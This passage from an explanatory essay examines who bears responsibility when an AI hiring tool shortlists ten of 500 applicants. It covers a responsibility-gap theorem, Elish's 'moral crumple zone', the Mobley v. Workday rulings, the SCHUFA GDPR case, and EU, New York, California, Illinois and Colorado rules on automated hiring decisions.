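The theorem doesn't apply to most shortlists because they involve no loop. The tool ranks 500 people once, the manager picks one of the ten on the shortlist, and nothing she does changes the ranking. A tool that reorders the remaining names each time she rejects someone would create a loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga advise stopping AI systems from adapting to human reviewers while a decision is under way.

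Even with a loop, the assumptions are hard to accept. The limit on foresight doesn't hold for outcomes that are likely anyway. The proof shows that a person's information reveals little about what an autonomous system will do, but people can predict a very likely outcome without that information. With 30 well-qualified applicants and ten places, for example, everyone involved can be certain that the list will leave out a qualified person, however independently the tool works.

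For unlikely outcomes, the second requirement creates a responsibility gap even when no AI is involved. Suppose a manager saves time by throwing away one in ten applications, unread and at random. She knows that each applicant has a 10% chance of being rejected this way, so her share of responsibility for any one of these rejections can be at most 10%. Nobody else is involved, so at least 90% belongs to no one. Most people would call her fully responsible, because she knowingly took the risk and the decision was hers alone. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that responsibility can always be fully allocated when there is no loop, but their method requires the members' foresight to add up to at least 1, and here it adds up to 0.1.

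The fourth requirement treats responsibility as a fixed quantity, but the example of the two people pushing the car casts doubt on this. Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge that courts sometimes hold each of several defendants liable for the whole harm, and they suggest assigning responsibility to groups instead of individuals. Software can also receive a share, so an allocation could satisfy all four requirements and still assign most of the responsibility in Nadia's case to the tool.

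A test of the theorem on 3,000 randomly generated systems found no exceptions. According to the paper, this checks that the model is consistent, not that it describes real workplaces. The theorem supports the case against dividing responsibility into percentages better than it supports the claim that nobody is responsible.

### The person placed to take the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the opposite danger, in which a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame for its failures. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but its light in the control room went out because the system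 had sent the command to close it. Much of the early blame went to the operators.

Our manager could easily end up in this position. Her name is on the rejection email, and the developer's contract may say that the customer makes all final decisions. Oexl and Grossman's experiment suggests that others would blame her for choosing, even if every option was bad. This also explains why a firm might want a human at the end of the process without giving her any real power. In the Zurich experiment, dictators delegated three times as often when they could be punished, and some consultants openly sell this protection. Bartling and Fischbacher quote one that offers interim executives who make unpopular decisions and then leave, so that the permanent leadership is "untainted by any residual negative feelings".

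However, many people at the end of such a process have power and use it, as the hotline staff in Allegheny County and the Danish recruiters did. Calling them crumple zones would be wrong, and would give an excuse to a colleague who had the same freedom and never used it. Knowing that someone is a crumple zone also doesn't tell us who deserves the blame instead. In Nadia's case, that still depends on who could have found the penalty for career breaks.

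Whether the manager is a crumple zone depends largely on what the firm asks of her and how much time it allows. Suppose the firm gives her access to the full list and tells her to make sure the tool has missed nobody. At two minutes each, reading the other 490 applications would take more than 16 hours. If she has one hour, the firm has given her a duty she can't perform, and it would be unfair to blame her for missing Nadia.

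Suppose instead that it asks her to read the ten applications just below the cut. That takes 20 minutes, and Nadia's is the first. If the manager skips this step, she shares responsibility for missing Nadia with the developer and the head of hiring. She would still not be responsible for missing an equally good applicant whom the tool had ranked 300th, because only someone with the time and authority to examine the tool or sample the whole pile could have found that person.

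## What courts and laws say about shortlists

If Nadia went to court over not getting an interview, the first dispute would probably be whether anyone had made a decision about her. The manager chose only among ten other people. The developer could say that it sells sorting software and its customers do the hiring. Many legal duties apply only to those who make a decision or strongly influence it, so Nadia's position depends on whether ranking 500 applicants and showing a recruiter ten of them counts as doing either.

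### The vendor as an employer's agent

The leading US case is a suit against Workday, whose software many large employers use to collect and screen applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017 without getting one. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection within an hour. He was also rejected for a job at Hewlett Packard that matched the contract work he was already doing there. In February 2023 he sued Workday, rather than the employers, for discrimination based on race, age and disability.

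The federal laws Mobley relied on apply to employers and employment agencies, and Workday said it was neither. Judge Rita Lin dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 but let him rewrite it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. That July, Lin (2024) allowed the main claims to proceed in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. The statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. She held that a company can be an agent if employers hand it a job they would traditionally do themselves, and that choosing who gets an interview is such a job. She drew no distinction between software and a person doing the choosing.

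Lin gave two examples of software whose makers would not be agents. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birthdate and then drops everyone over 40, neither the spreadsheet company nor the email company that delivers the rejections has taken part in choosing. Workday's tools, as Mobley describes them, recommend some applicants and reject others, so they are part of the decision even if a person at the employer makes the hire.

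Lin rejected Mobley's other theory, that Workday was an employment agency. Agencies "procure" workers, meaning they find them, but Mobley had found the jobs himself. A tool like Jobindex's, which searches a database for people to approach, looks more like an agency in this sense, but Lin did not have to consider such a tool.

She reasoned in part that if vendors could not be liable, nobody would be liable in some cases. At the hearing, she asked about a vendor that knowingly sold a tool that rejected graduates of historically Black colleges, without telling its customers. Workday's lawyer accepted that nobody could sue the employers for intentional discrimination unless they knew what the tool was doing.

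Lin dismissed Mobley's own claims of intentional discrimination because he had not pointed to any sign that Workday intended its customers to discriminate. His remaining claims are about disparate impact, which occurs when a practice disadvantages a protected group, whatever the purpose of the practice.

### Who has been denied a recommendation?

Workday also argued that its tools do not recommend anybody. One of them, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in a job advertisement with those in an application and reports the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Employers can ignore the result or turn the feature off.

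Lin rejected this argument in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). She wrote that taking part in a decision is broader than rejecting people automatically, so an applicant with a "low" score could count as having been denied a recommendation. She let the age claim go ahead as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over could join.

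An applicant belongs to the group only if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened their application and the result was not a recommendation to hire. Workday must also have passed that result to the employer or rejected the applicant automatically. Elsewhere in the order, Lin describes the group as including people whose applications Workday withheld from the employer, which is what happens to the 490 under a closed shortlist. It is less clear whether someone ranked seventh on the list of ten belongs, and Lin told the two sides to work out which ranks or scores count as a recommendation.

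The group excludes people whom the employer screened out by its own criteria, even if Workday's software applied those criteria. If our firm sets the tool to drop everyone without a nursing licence, the firm alone has chosen that rule, but the vendor has taken part if the tool has learned on its own to rate nurses with career breaks as a poor match.

Few of the 490 could prove that they would have got the job. Lin also held that applicants who want a court to stop the practice need not prove this, because the injury is having to compete on unequal terms. They may have to show more to get money. If Nadia sought compensation, it would matter a great deal that she would have ranked fourth without the penalty.

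Workday objected that the group could include hundreds of millions of people, since employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period. That number includes rejections in which its AI played no part, so it is a poor measure of how many people the AI affected. Lin replied that the scale of the alleged discrimination was no reason not to notify applicants about the case. Applicants had until March 7, 2026 to join, according to KCCR's *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software*, a repost of an announcement by the plaintiffs' lawyers.

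### The rulings of 2026

In March 2026 Workday argued that the federal age discrimination law lets employees, but not job applicants, sue over disparate impact. It pointed out that Congress had tried and failed to amend the law to cover applicants. HR Dive reported that Lin disagreed, but dismissed some claims under California law until the plaintiffs could tie them more closely to the state. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, the employment lawyer Heather Bussing summed up the order's effect as "not much, carry on" and thought that press coverage had exaggerated it.

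The plaintiffs rewrote their complaint again, and on June 22 Lin let most of the amended claims proceed. She held that California's anti-discrimination law can apply even to applicants who live elsewhere, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters in the state. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, reports that she also held that a vendor is directly responsible under that law for its own part in the screening, and that plaintiffs don't first have to show that its customers are liable.

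Another of the claims resembles Nadia's. One plaintiff, who has asthma and has survived cancer, says the software treats signs such as medical leave as evidence of poor health. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) gives gaps in employment history as another example. But Nadia took her break to care for her father, so disability law wouldn't normally help her. She would have to show that the penalty for career breaks disadvantages a protected group, most likely women. If men in the applicant pool had taken as many breaks as women, she would probably have no discrimination claim, even if the penalty had nothing to do with the job.

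Lin dismissed a claim by an Asian American plaintiff because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add it. She also struck out a new theory that Workday's use of the same procedures to hire its own staff made it liable as an employer.

Workday says the claims are false. It told HR Dive that its tools make no hiring decisions, that customers keep full control of hiring, and that the technology assesses applicants only on their job qualifications. Under Lin's reading of the law, the first two points are not a complete defence, because a vendor can take part in a decision without making it. The third could be one if the evidence shows that the tools do not disadvantage older, Black, female or disabled applicants.

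No court has decided whether Workday's tools discriminate or whether the company is liable. The rulings so far mean only that the claims are plausible enough to investigate, and they come from one trial judge, whom other judges need not follow. In the latest reported ruling, Lin refused to let Workday appeal the age question immediately, while both sides were still gathering evidence (Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit*, 2026).

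Federal agencies are unlikely to bring similar cases. President Trump ordered them in April 2025 to stop using the disparate impact theory, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* notes.

Employers are still liable. Lin started from the premise that they can't escape liability by delegating. A lawyer quoted in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) says employers will be liable for a vendor's mistakes even if the vendor advertises its product as free of bias.

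### Suits with a different theory

An older case resembles Lin's spreadsheet example. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a suit by the EEOC, which said the company had programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. One applicant discovered this by applying again with a later date of birth. Because the employer had written the rule itself, the case did not raise the question of whether the software had made a decision.

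Two job seekers tried another approach in January 2026. They sued Eightfold AI, a company that scores applicants for employers, under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. This 1970 law covers companies that compile reports on people for lenders, landlords and employers. The plaintiffs say Eightfold's scores and profiles are such reports. If a court agrees, applicants could see what the company holds on them and dispute mistakes, and employers would have to give applicants a copy of the report before rejecting them because of it. Eightfold denies the allegations.

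This theory doesn't depend on who made the decision, because a company can owe these duties just for supplying the report. It doesn't require discrimination either, so Nadia could challenge a mistake in her record without showing that it hurt women as a group. But a penalty for a career break she really took is not a factual mistake, so the right to dispute errors might not remove it.

### When a score is itself the decision

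The Court of Justice of the European Union faced a similar argument in a credit case (C-634/21) decided in December 2023. The German company SCHUFA gives lenders a score for how likely a person is to repay. A lender turned down an applicant known as OQ, who then asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained the method in outline but kept the weightings secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

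Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. If a lender makes the decision and one of its employees signs it, Article 22 might not apply to anyone.

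The court ruled that the score itself is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to a refusal. The judges also worried that a different ruling would leave a gap in protection. SCHUFA could have refused to explain the score because it had made no decision, and the lender could not have explained it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

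The court did not say how strong the reliance must be, and it was not considering job applications. But the introduction to the GDPR mentions online recruiting without human intervention as an example of what Article 22 covers. If a recruiter sees only the ten names a tool picks from 500 applicants, the ranking alone decides the outcome for the other 490, however carefully she interviews the ten. If she reads all 500 applications and sometimes picks people the tool ranked low, she is probably not drawing strongly on the ranking.

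A glance at the rejected applications wouldn't be enough to avoid Article 22. In 2018 guidance, European data protection authorities said that human involvement must be more than a token gesture and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

Who owes the duties depends on how the employer obtained the ranking. A developer that only runs the tool on the employer's instructions would normally count as the employer's data processor, so the employer would answer to Nadia. An agency that keeps its own database and sells scores to many firms is more like SCHUFA, which collected the data and calculated the scores for its own business.

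In February 2025 the same court also ruled that people subject to an automated decision can demand an understandable explanation of how the system used their data (C-203/22). The case was brought by an Austrian whom a mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract. If a company says the information is a trade secret, it must give it to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

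Reliance on the algorithm's output matters differently in the two main cases. Under the SCHUFA ruling, it determines whether there was an automated decision. In the Workday case, Lin allowed the collective action regardless of how much weight particular employers gave the recommendations. Employers might have followed some low scores and ignored others, but all the applicants had competed under the same system.

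### The AI Act and preparatory tasks

The EU's AI Act classifies tools by their intended use. Its high-risk category includes systems intended to "analyse and filter job applications" and to evaluate candidates. The developer of such a system must manage its risks, document how it works, and design it so that people can oversee it effectively. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027.

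Under Article 14, the people overseeing the tool must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The employer must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These requirements are easier to apply to the ten shortlisted applicants than to the 490 rejected ones, because a recruiter can't reverse a rejection she never sees. Article 14 does not explicitly require access to the rejected applications, though a developer could reasonably conclude that overseeing a filtering tool requires it. The experiment with human resources and banking professionals also suggests that people who can override a system won't necessarily use that power well.

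Article 6(3) exempts a system on the high-risk list if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. One way to qualify is to perform only "a preparatory task" for an assessment. A developer might argue that preparing a shortlist is such a task.

The argument fails for most such tools because the exemption never covers a system that profiles people. Profiling means using personal data automatically to evaluate someone, for instance by predicting performance at work. A tool that ranks 500 people by how well they suit a job does this. The Act's introduction gives simpler examples of preparatory tasks, such as indexing files or translating documents. Software that puts every résumé into the same layout could therefore be exempt, but not software that picks the best ten. A filter that only checks whether applicants hold a nursing licence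 is harder to classify, because sorting people by a known fact does not necessarily involve evaluating them, and a simple enough filter may not count as AI.

The postponement came from an amendment that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. The proposal kept the profiling limit but would have let developers claim the exemption without registering their systems in a public database, making doubtful claims harder for outsiders to find.

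### How much influence is enough?

American cities and states differ on how much a tool must influence a decision before the law applies, and New York City's Local Law 144 sets one of the highest thresholds. It covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions. Under the city's rules, a tool does this when the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other sources, including human judgement.

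If a firm gives the tool's score a weight of 40%, and experience and education 30% each, the law applies because the score outweighs each of the other factors. If the firm changes the weights to 30% for the score and 35% for each of the others, the law no longer applies, although the score still affects who gets an interview. A firm that shows its recruiter only the top ten of 500 applicants can't avoid the law this way, because the tool's output is the only reason the other 490 were left out.

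California has two sets of rules with different thresholds. Its employment rules, in force since October 2025, cover any computational process that makes a decision about employment or "facilitates human decision making". Under these rules, a company that screens applicants using such a system can be an employer's agent, which is close to Lin's view of federal law. The state's privacy rules cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions, meaning that the business uses the output without human involvement. A human counts as involved only if she knows how to interpret the output, reviews it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Businesses that already use such technology have until January 2027 to comply.

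Since January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has prohibited employers from using AI in recruitment or hiring in a way that has a discriminatory effect. The law doesn't specify how much the AI must have contributed. Employers must also give notice that they use AI for these purposes. The statute mentions notice only to "an employee", but draft rules from the state's Department of Human Rights extended the requirement to applicants.

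In 2024, Colorado's legislature passed a broader act covering systems that make an important decision or are a "substantial factor" in one. To be a substantial factor, a system only had to assist in the decision and be capable of altering its outcome. Lawmakers revisited the act before it took effect and delayed its start from February to June 2026, so the original text is more useful as an example of a legal threshold than as a guide to employers' current duties there.

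The table applies each threshold to two recruiters who use the same tool. One sees only the ten names the tool shortlists, and the other reads all 500 applications and treats the tool's score as a minor factor.

| Rule | Influence required | Sees only ten | Reads all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal law, on Lin's reading | The vendor's tool takes part by recommending or rejecting | Covered | Probably covered |
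| GDPR, after SCHUFA | The recruiter draws strongly on the score | Covered | Probably not |
| EU AI Act | The tool is intended to filter or evaluate applicants | Covered | Covered |
| New York City | The score outweighs every other criterion or overrules them | Covered | Not covered |
| California employment rules | The tool facilitates a human decision | Covered | Covered |
| California privacy rules | No human is properly involved | Covered | Not covered |
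| Illinois | The employer uses AI in hiring | Covered | Covered |
| Colorado's 2024 act, as passed | The score assists and could alter the outcome | Covered | Covered |

The closed shortlist is covered in every row, but for different reasons. The two California rows show that, even within one state, a tool can count as part of a decision for one purpose but not for another.

An employer can't reliably move from the third column to the fourth by adding a "view all applicants" button, because the GDPR, New York City and California privacy tests depend on how people use the output. The employer's logs could show that the recruiter never pressed the button.

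### Who owes what to whom

These rules require very different things when they apply. The next table lists the main duties for the recruiter who sees only ten names. It assumes that an outside developer supplies the tool and that the employer and applicants fall within each law's general scope.

| Rule | What the developer owes | What the employer owes |
|---|---|---|
| US federal law, on Lin's reading | Applicants: no unlawful discrimination, if it acts as the employer's agent | Applicants: no unlawful discrimination |
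| GDPR | Applicants: the same as the employer, if it produces scores for its own business | Applicants: a valid exception to the ban, an explanation, and usually human review and a chance to contest the result |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Employers: instructions and a design that allows oversight. Regulators: technical documentation | Applicants: notice, and an explanation on request. Regulators: access to logs |
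| New York City | No direct duty | Applicants: at least ten business days' notice. The public: a summary of a yearly independent audit |
| California employment rules | Applicants: no unlawful discrimination, if it acts as an agent | Applicants: no unlawful discrimination. It must also keep records for four years |
| Illinois | No direct duty under the AI provisions | Applicants: no discriminatory effect, and notice under the draft rules |
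| Colorado's 2024 act, as passed | Employers: documentation. Applicants: reasonable care against discrimination | Applicants: reasonable care, notice, reasons for a rejection and a chance to appeal |

The duties to explain would help Nadia most. In New York City, she might learn that the employer uses a tool and find a published audit, but the audit would compare results by sex and race and would not mention career breaks. In the EU, she could ask under the GDPR how the system had used her data. A proper answer should show that the break lowered her score. She could then ask for a person to review her application.

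California's employment rules make an employer's testing for bias relevant to a discrimination claim, so a firm can use thorough testing of its tool as evidence in its defense, and a court may hold a lack of testing against it. The four-year record-keeping rule also gives an applicant a better chance of obtaining the data the tool used to rank her.

None of these rules expressly requires an employer to interview anyone the algorithm left off the shortlist. A firm could give notice, publish its audit, train its recruiter and keep every record without learning that the applicant ranked eleventh was better than the ten it saw. Most of the US rules would give that applicant no remedy for being left off unless she belongs to a group that the tool puts at a disadvantage.
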